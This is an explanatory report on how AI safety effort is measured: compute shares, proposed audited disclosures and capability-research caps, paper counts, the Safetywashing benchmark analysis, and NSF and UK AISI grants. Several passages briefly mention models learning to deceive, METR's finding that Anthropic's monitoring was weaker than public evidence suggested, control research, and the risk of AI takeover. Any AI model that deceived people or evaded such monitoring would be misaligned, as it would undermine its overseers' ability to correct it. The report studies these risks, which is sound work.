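Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has promoted its stated purpose. The directors choose the standards for measuring this. They could report the safety share of R&D compute or list published papers and completed tests, and either would meet the legal requirement.

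### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Other companies' financial accounts are a poor substitute for a compute disclosure. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta each report a single research and development expense that covers products such as phones and headsets as well as AI. Even if the exact cost of Google DeepMind's safety teams were known, Alphabet's accounts would not show what share of Alphabet's AI research spending went to them.

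Smaller companies that do little besides AI can be easier to examine. The accounts of Z.ai and Minimax, for example, separate spending on research compute from spending on staff, but Epoch AI's breakdown of those accounts includes no figure for safety.

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and public disclosure. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

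A low grade doesn't mean that a company spends little. Meta could have a large safety team that publishes few of its policies, and a small company could earn a respectable grade with well-written documents. The grades are more useful as evidence against the idea that the companies that say the most about safety have solved the problem, since even the best grades were mediocre. They are also a year old and may be out of date, because the industry changes quickly.

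### How an audited disclosure would work

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed replacing occasional figures like Anthropic's with regular, audited ones. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the general case, and Dean and Larsen describe the steps.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any other jobs or agents it started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model and the amount of text, and whether the company later used that text for training.
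2. The company converts different chips into one unit. For example, if a new chip does as much work in an hour as an older one does in three, each of its hours counts as three.
3. People and AI systems sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, because of faults, spare machines or new equipment that had not started work.
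4. The company publishes the result with its methods, the conversion rates, an estimate of its errors and descriptions of sample projects.
5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Some customers have contracts that forbid the company from keeping their conversations, so the logs would record how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for. Lifland expects an auditor to check whether the chips it can see are doing what the company reports, and whether the company has chips it hasn't mentioned. Companies could misreport either, so Dean and Larsen want them to publish this information in documents where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety frameworks that California law already requires and later moving to financial reports.

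The system is meant mainly to slow AI development, and a better view of safety budgets is a side benefit. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing down needs a system like this. If governments only delayed large training runs, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and a company would use them all at once when its run was allowed. Lifland calls this a "software overhang". Preventing it requires measuring and limiting the compute used for research. Limits on one project may not be enough. For example, OpenAI's restrictions on a single model barely changed the company's total compute use.

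The public part of the system is the most important for someone who only wants to know what companies spend on safety. Lifland considers it less essential than the audit, because a regulator could enforce a limit on capability research without sharing the figures with anyone else.

### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen want companies to limit capability research to a fixed percentage of their compute once those companies publish audited figures. They illustrate the change with an invented company.

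| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count toward the limit, so capability work falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers and 7 to other research. A cap on capability research does not set a minimum for safety research, so the company could obey it and give all 46 points to customers, who pay for them. Lawmakers who also want more safety research would have to require it separately.

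The example also shows how misleading a share of R&D compute can be. Research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4 points out of 68, or 5.9 percent, which is close to Anthropic's figure, to 11 points out of 30, or 37 percent. The company now exceeds the one-third share that Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for in 2024, but the amount of this research has less than tripled. Most of the rise in the percentage comes from cutting capability research.

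Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to prepare stronger rules. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say the estimate is rough and that they aren't very confident in any single detail.

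The main alternative to a cap on AI R&D compute is a deployment lag, which would let a company use only older models for its AI research, such as those trained at least six months earlier. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has argued for blocking the internal use of new models instead of reallocating compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find the two policies about equally good, with a slight preference for the cap. Ideally, they would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect over time. Enforcing a lag would still require an auditor to know what the company's chips were doing, because the policy fails if anyone secretly uses a restricted model for research.

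### Deciding which work counts

All of these figures depend on sorting research into categories, and the hardest projects to sort are often the ones safety researchers care about most. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that experts would apply consistently and that would slow AI progress even if companies redesigned their projects to suit it. They point out that calling everything an AI company does capability research would meet both tests. They reject this rule because it would leave companies no room to use compute for safety, and because selling access to models spreads both power and knowledge about what the models can do. If their more complicated definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider removing its exemption for narrow safety work.

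Dean and Larsen describe the boundary in several ways. They first define capability compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", but they define the other research category as work with "minimal" effects, and they count the internal use of models as safety work if it has no "significant" effect. A project that made a model slightly better would be capability research under the first wording but might not be under the others. They don't think the exact line matters much, as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work on the wrong side of it. That is reasonable for a cap that cuts capability research by more than two-thirds, but the exact line matters much more when measuring a safety share of a few percent.

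Suppose a company uses 68 percent of its compute for R&D, including 4 percentage points for work that is plainly safety research and 8 for work that helps with both safety and capabilities. Safety takes 5.9 percent of R&D compute under the strict rule, which counts only the plainly safety work, and 17.6 percent if the mixed projects also count. The company could honestly report either figure, and an auditor could confirm it.

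Filtering training data is one kind of work that is hard to classify as safety or capability research. Dean and Larsen list it among the central examples of capability research, because cleaner data makes better models. But a developer might also filter its data to remove instructions for making weapons, which could make the model slightly less capable. An auditor would have to look at what the filter removes, because the log entries for the two kinds of filtering would be much the same.

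Tests are hard to classify for a different reason. When a company measures how well a new model can hack, it can use the result to judge whether the model is safe to release, and its training team can use the same result to see which skills still need work. Because one run serves both purposes, even perfect records of the chips involved would not settle how to classify the test.

Monitoring is a third problem, since a company with more dangerous agents needs more of it. If OpenAI's monitoring counted as safety work, one-sixth of the compute on its riskiest projects would be for safety, and the safety share would rise every time the company started another risky project. It seems better to report monitoring separately, as Dean and Larsen do with classifiers for misuse, and to leave it out of the research total.

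The safety share would leave out some safety research. A university group that pays for access to Claude to study deception is a customer, so its chip-hours would count as serving customers. A company that gave outside researchers generous access could then report a smaller safety share than one that did the same research itself. A separate line for outside safety researchers would solve this if the company could identify them.

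Westover and Sheffield would ignore activities that use very little compute, because moving them from one category to another would hardly change the total. That makes sense for a cap. But much theoretical safety work uses very little compute, so even a well-audited compute disclosure would not show whether a company employed a few theorists or hundreds.

### Spending and safety

A company could devote a third of its R&D compute to safety and still have dangerous models, because the research might fail or the company might ignore the findings. A company that spends little on safety could also be fairly safe if its models were too weak to do much harm.

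METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has given some reason to take this seriously. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions was low as of July, the month of the 6 percent figure. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples, left out of the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

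If METR is right, the safety share in July does little to explain why the risk was low, and the risk could be much higher at the same share once the models are more capable. The 6 percent might be too small or going to the wrong projects. Finding out which is true would require evidence about results, such as whether a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive people in unfamiliar situations.

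Outsiders who ask for that kind of evidence may not be able to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

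Auditors of compute would probably face the same difficulty. A total such as 6 percent reveals little about a company's work, but Dean and Larsen also want companies to describe a sample of the projects behind the total. A description detailed enough to prove that a project has nothing to do with capabilities might also reveal to a rival what the company is working on.

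## Counting papers to measure how much research is about safety

Outsiders can count published papers without seeing a company's compute logs or accounts. Recent counts of safety's share of AI research range from about 3 to 15 percent, mostly because they cover different papers and use different definitions of safety.

### How a count works

Researchers choose a body of papers, such as everything accepted at certain conferences, and decide what counts as safety research. They then sort the papers, usually by searching for keywords or having an AI model read the titles and abstracts. Finally, they divide the number of safety papers by the total.

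For example, a collection of 1,000 papers might give these results:

| Definition of safety research | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and dangerous capabilities | 20 | 2% |
| Also robustness and explainability | 60 | 6% |
| Also bias and privacy | 100 | 10% |

The share of research that counts as safety depends as much on which papers are included in the total as on how safety is defined. If 500 of 1,000 papers only apply existing AI methods to crops or medical scans, leaving them out doubles safety's share under each definition.

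Small sorting errors can greatly distort the count because safety papers are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 papers are about safety, and a classifier finds all 30 but wrongly labels 1 percent of the other 970 as safety papers. The count would be about 40, a third too high, even though the classifier sorted 99 percent of the papers correctly.

### Safety's share of all AI papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to its *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes robustness, explainability and bias, but not most work on privacy. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept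 the rules that were correct for at least 74 percent of the articles they selected. It used these rules to label a larger set, trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in its collection.

The newest edition, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, which is 21 percent of the world total, so the total must be about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share is about 3 percent.

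| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

About 4.5 percent of American AI articles and 1.5 percent of Chinese ones are about safety. In both countries, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole, which grew by 35 percent in the United States and 119 percent in China.

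Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452) and Stanford (445). Google led the companies with 363. Its articles averaged about 200 citations each, twice as many as those of any other institution in the top ten.

The previous edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research, and growth of 312 percent over the period. That share doesn't seem comparable with the new edition's 3 percent. In the earlier edition, 30 percent of the safety articles, or about 13,500, had at least one American author. The new edition has fewer American articles, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have been a much bigger year. ETO has probably changed its data or its classifier, so some of the apparent rise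 in safety's share may come from the method.

### Safety at the main AI conferences

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences. It found 1,521 in 2025, up 19 percent from 1,278 in 2024. These papers made up about 8 percent of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences, a share the report describes as flat since 2019. The other two conferences specialise in ethics and fairness, and most of their papers count as responsible AI.

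HAI's share is higher than ETO's partly because HAI searches for keywords on privacy as well as fairness, transparency, and security and safety. Only 641 of its 1,521 papers were about security and safety, though that was the largest of the four topics. The choice of papers probably matters too, since the big conferences mainly publish new AI methods, while ETO's collection includes many articles that apply AI to other fields.

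The two also differ on countries. In HAI's count, the United States led China 788 papers to 322 in 2024, but China led 812 to 394 in 2025. HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But a country's output rarely halves in a year when the field is growing, so a change in how HAI assigned papers to countries may explain part of the reversal.

A 2026 count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, uses a narrower definition of safety. An AI model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three of the same conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. It sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covered misalignment and the risks of frontier systems. Its share of papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent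 in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

The two conference counts now give almost the same share, but HAI's share barely changed over the years in which the narrower one rose 25-fold. The starting points explain most of the difference. For 2019, the narrow count included 9 safety papers, while HAI counted 329 on responsible AI. Few researchers were writing about misaligned language models in 2019, but many were already writing about bias, privacy and explainability. Misalignment has clearly become a much more common topic, but the narrow count doesn't show that the conferences used to ignore harm from AI.

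Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest safety topic, with 657 papers. Methods of training models to be aligned came next, with 457. Only nine were about control, meaning ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

Most of the growth in safety papers between 2019 and 2026 came from people outside the specialised field, as one would expect if safety were becoming an ordinary part of computer science. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a specialised safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the researchers could check had one. The researchers think they missed about a tenth of these links, which is too few to change the result.

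### What AI companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the most detailed map of company research, but it is now mainly useful as history. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorts each paper into its single best-fitting category.

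| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or behavior | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | 1% |
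| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each topic helps a company's reputation, prepares it for regulation and makes its products more useful. Companies benefit most clearly from research on human feedback, which improves products as well as safety. They have among the least to gain from research on model organisms, which does little for products. A demonstration that a model can learn to deceive people might also alarm the public and encourage regulation. It might make the company easier to sue, since a court could find that it had known of the danger.

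Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, donors or universities paid for it. This agrees with the economic argument that companies neglect safety work whose benefits go mostly to others. But commercial incentives don't fully explain which safety research companies do. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason.

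The zeros in the table are partly due to the search method. The search covered only papers in a public archive that had safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies, so it missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. An earlier version of the study also left out relevant papers because of an error in the code.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) made a broader count that added Meta and Microsoft and compared the five companies with six American universities. It covered generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, including research on products already in use. Of 9,439 papers, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. Based on the totals, these appear to make up about 15 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

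Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or persuasion. Research on bias had become almost entirely academic. The 15 percent is therefore mostly work on models before release. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies are best placed to see what goes wrong with their products, but have financial reasons not to study it openly.

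### Posts and papers since 2016

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked at trends in 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. An AI model classified each work as safety, capabilities or something else based on its title. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. At Anthropic it fell steadily, which the author called the biggest surprise.

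According to the post, the companies should not be compared directly. DeepMind's index lists research papers of all kinds, including scientific applications, while companies choose which blog posts to put on their website's front page. OpenAI also seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts.

Safety's share of Anthropic's posts could have fallen even if the company does as much safety research as before, because it now has more products to write about. The count also appears to leave out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its shorter safety studies. The trend is better evidence of what Anthropic wants to publicise than of how it spends its money.

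### Whether safety research is distinct from capability research

All these counts rely on a paper's stated subject. A paper might present a method for making models "truthful" that mostly makes them more knowledgeable, which any developer would want anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this problem might be by examining the benchmarks, or standard tests, that safety researchers use to measure progress. They call presenting capability improvements as safety advances "safetywashing".

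Their method has three steps:

1. They collect the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives a table *B* with *m* rows and *b* columns.
2. They find the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the set of weights that best captures how the models differ. A model's capability score is its row of *B* multiplied by these weights and added up.
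3. They rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculate how well the rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 percent.

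Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. A single capability score captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is above that level is hard to tell apart from a capability test. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40 percent low.

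| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions (used in research on overseeing AI) | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
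| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject. One example is calibration, where a model does well if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy on language tasks, while another measure had a 20 percent correlation.

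Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave a problem to capability researchers if larger models will probably solve it anyway. Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge got worse as models improved, so research on them needs its own funding. They also describe how money can encourage safetywashing, in which researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

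### Objections and later tests

Readers raised objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by members of the same team. One pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training. The correlation between capability and benchmark scores would then reflect how companies happened to build their models, and choosing different models could change it. Another noted that a benchmark's scores might follow capability closely but vary too little between models for a company to use them to advertise progress.

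In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show a causal link and might not hold for later models. He called them a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist, and thought the method worked best for models trained in similar ways. He also partly accepted the point about small differences.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to worry that results depend on which models are tested. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but 0.16 across 20 models. With a score that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records, the correlation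 across the 20 models was 0.71. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so their strongest results are less likely to be due to chance, but those models date from 2024 or earlier.

Other follow-ups suggest that safety isn't a single property that a benchmark could capture. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* to compare the benchmarks that were only weakly related to capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of these were also only weakly related to one another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that choosing a different one could reverse a conclusion about safety.

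Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks rather than papers, so their results don't mean that half of all safety papers are really capability research. They also left out fields without established benchmarks, including interpretability, which accounts for 28 percent of the safety papers in the 2026 conference count and 24 percent of those in the 2024 company study. And a benchmark whose scores correlate with capability across many models can still be useful for comparing two ways of training the same model. The correlation test is therefore better for questioning a company's claim that its new model is safer than for correcting a count of papers.

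### Unpublished work, effort and quality

Companies keep much of their research private, some kinds more than others. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. It publishes eight of the safety projects, because they help its reputation, and 12 of the capability projects, because the rest would help its rivals. Safety then makes up 40 percent of its papers but 10 percent of its projects. This is one reason safety's share of a company's papers could be far above its share of the company's compute, which Anthropic put at about 6 percent. But Delaney and colleagues think companies may also hold back safety research on robustness, because it would show attackers how the defences work.

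Outside companies, some work never becomes a paper. Arb Research, a group that reviews the field's output, tries to include early ideas but says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". The conference counts also leave out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

Counts usually give every paper the same weight, so a proof that took one person a month counts as much as an experiment that took 30 people and millions of chip-hours. Strauss and colleagues correct for part of this by dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half of it. But the method doesn't show how long anyone worked or who paid for the work, and a company may have funded some of the university authors.

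Citations are the usual substitute for a measure of quality. In ETO's previous edition, safety articles averaged 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles generally. Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, but not that it made any system safer. R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe records, illustrates the difference. Its official score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Because slightly more than half the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

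## Government grants for safety research in universities

Public grant records, unlike counts of papers, usually show who paid for the research. They also show the conditions attached to the money, which companies and donors seldom publish. The clearest American example of a grant programme solely for safety research is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the NSF opened in 2023. Its first round awarded about $11 million, a little over 1 percent of the agency's annual AI spending.

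### From call to award

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, so the programme could cover a chatbot, a self-driving car or the software that balances a power grid. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years. Researchers could request up to $800,000 over three years for a "foundation" project or up to $1.5 million over four years for a "synergy" project. NSF expected to fund at most five foundation projects and four synergy projects per deadline, which would cost $10 million if each received the maximum grant. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply.

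Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave NSF $5 million for the programme. The call also names Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. If the $5 million was all that donors gave, they covered a quarter of the planned $20 million.

NSF kept the donors out of the funding decisions. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. The donors could watch the review, read the proposals and see the reviews without the reviewers' names, and they would later get information from the grantees' reports. They probably had more influence before the call for proposals came out, because NSF wrote it around goals it shared with them.

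Every proposal needed four sections on safety, and NSF would return any proposal that lacked one without reviewing it:

1. Components: which parts of the system learn from data, and why they suit the task.
2. Rationale: what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, as a mathematical statement or a measurable result, and why that matters.
3. Safety plan: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a method for finding out how far it is.
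4. Validation: how the researchers would check their claims by simulation, with a prototype or on a working system. Synergy projects had to use a working system.

NSF also refused to consider projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance, for example by raising accuracy on standard tasks. Ren and colleagues called such work "safetywashing" the following year. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers too, so it was using the narrow definition of safety, which treats security as a separate field.

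### What the money went to

NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, slightly more than it had planned. Two of the grants, one foundation grant and one synergy grant, involved members of the same robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

Most of the projects were about machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team would build software that monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. University of Virginia researchers would search for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software so that it doesn't fail the same way again. Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study power systems under unusual conditions. Only two of the 11 summaries are plainly about generative AI. A Harvard project is on mathematical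 assurances that such systems will not stray from their intended behavior, and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois is on verifying what AI programs generate.

The grantees' backgrounds help to explain this. In February 2025 Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a meeting of researchers from both rounds, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that most of them came from control theory, formal methods (proving things about software) or the study of computer-controlled machines. People in these fields already had exact definitions of safety. Suppose a drone flies at height *z*(*t*) in a room whose ceiling is at height *c*. The drone is safe if

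*c* − *z*(*t*) ≥ 0 at every time *t*,

and an engineer can try to prove that a controller which starts the drone below the ceiling will always keep it there. Nobody has a comparable formula for a chatbot that doesn't deceive its users. The workshop participants noted that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no analytical form. NSF did accept evidence from experiments as well as proofs, so work on chatbots was eligible. But a call that asks for a precise definition of safety will suit researchers who have had one for decades.

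NSF made a second set of awards in 2024 and now lists the programme as archived. The original call covered fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so the agency seems to have planned only two rounds. A four-year project from the second round could still run until 2028.

### Safety's share of NSF's AI spending

In fiscal year 2023, NSF put more than $800 million into AI, including about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 with More to Come*. The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems therefore equaled at most 1.4 percent of that amount, or about 1 percent if donors paid for a quarter of the round. If NSF had spent a third of its AI funding on safety research, as Bengio and colleagues call for, the total would have been about $267 million, roughly 24 times the size of the round.

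But the 1 percent covers only one programme. A grant to make image recognition more robust could count as safety research and still come from an ordinary computer science programme. GovCIO Media lists "trustworthy AI" as one of four areas of NSF's AI work, alongside new technology, social problems and training, but gives no funding figure for it. NSF has also funded research on fairness in AI through a joint programme with Amazon.

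The total is even harder to calculate because of the National AI Research Institutes, large research centres, mostly at universities, that NSF funds together with other agencies. In 2023 NSF and its partners announced $140 million for seven new institutes, an average of $20 million each. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* lists ethical and trustworthy AI among their subjects, but also cybersecurity, climate change and the study of the brain. Counting one of the seven as a safety institute raises NSF's safety share from 1.4 to about 3.9 percent, and counting all seven, because each promises trustworthy AI in some form, raises it to 19 percent. Neither figure is a proper share, since other agencies paid for part of the institutes and the money covers several years.

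NSF's published totals don't show how much of its AI spending goes to safety. Someone could find out by reading the public summaries of the 500 or so new projects and sorting them by a stated definition of safety research, much as researchers have done with conference papers.

### The American budget and the AI Action Plan

For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut and approved $8.75 billion. The proposed cut was hundreds of times larger than the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, and university safety groups also depend on ordinary grants for their students and equipment. The general science budget therefore probably matters more to these groups than any single call for safety proposals.

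*America's AI Action Plan*, which the administration published in July 2025, recommended a research programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness to attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it in collaboration with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan also recommended giving these subjects priority in the next national strategy for AI research. The programme would be broader than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which excluded work on attackers. But the plan set aside no money for it, so agencies would have to use existing funds or get more from Congress.

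### A safety institute that gives grants

In Britain, much of the money comes through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Unlike the US National Science Foundation, which funds research across the sciences, AISI has its own safety researchers, who can use the results of the work it funds.

The first grants from the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, were for "systemic" safety, meaning the protection of hospitals, banks, transport and other services that increasingly depend on AI. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* offered 12 months of funding in partnership with two other public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 winners, with up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most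 in total.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It funds research on misuse, cyberattacks, safeguards and failures in critical systems. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world can apply for £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects.

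The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Grants* describes a much closer relationship with applicants than NSF has. An AISI employee, called a research sponsor, works with each shortlisted applicant on the full proposal, typically for about two weeks. AISI then aims to decide within four weeks, whereas NSF tries to answer within six months. After the award, AISI holds regular progress meetings and pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on agreed milestones.

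This should quickly produce research that AISI can use in its own tests. But applicants who write a proposal with the funder's staff have less reason to question the funder's priorities. Payment in arrears is also easier for a large university, which can cover salaries while it waits, than for a small non-profit. AISI makes exceptions only case by case.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is AISI's largest grant programme, and it is a pooled fund, which governments, companies and donors all pay into. AISI launched it on July 30, 2025 with over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. (Open Philanthropy also funds Transformer.)

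The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two problems to choose from: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers had six weeks to apply for the first round, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners, at most 7.5 percent of the applications, in early 2026. By then new partners had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

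OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £12 million that AISI added after the launch, making it the source of about a fifth of the £27 million fund. The other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and several donors. The announcement doesn't break down their contributions, so we can't count the £27 million as government spending. It also doesn't show how much of the total is cash. AISI can also offer grantees cloud computing and access to models, which cost a company less to provide than their list price.

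AISI deliberately chose people from many fields, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a way to train models whose results are easier to predict.

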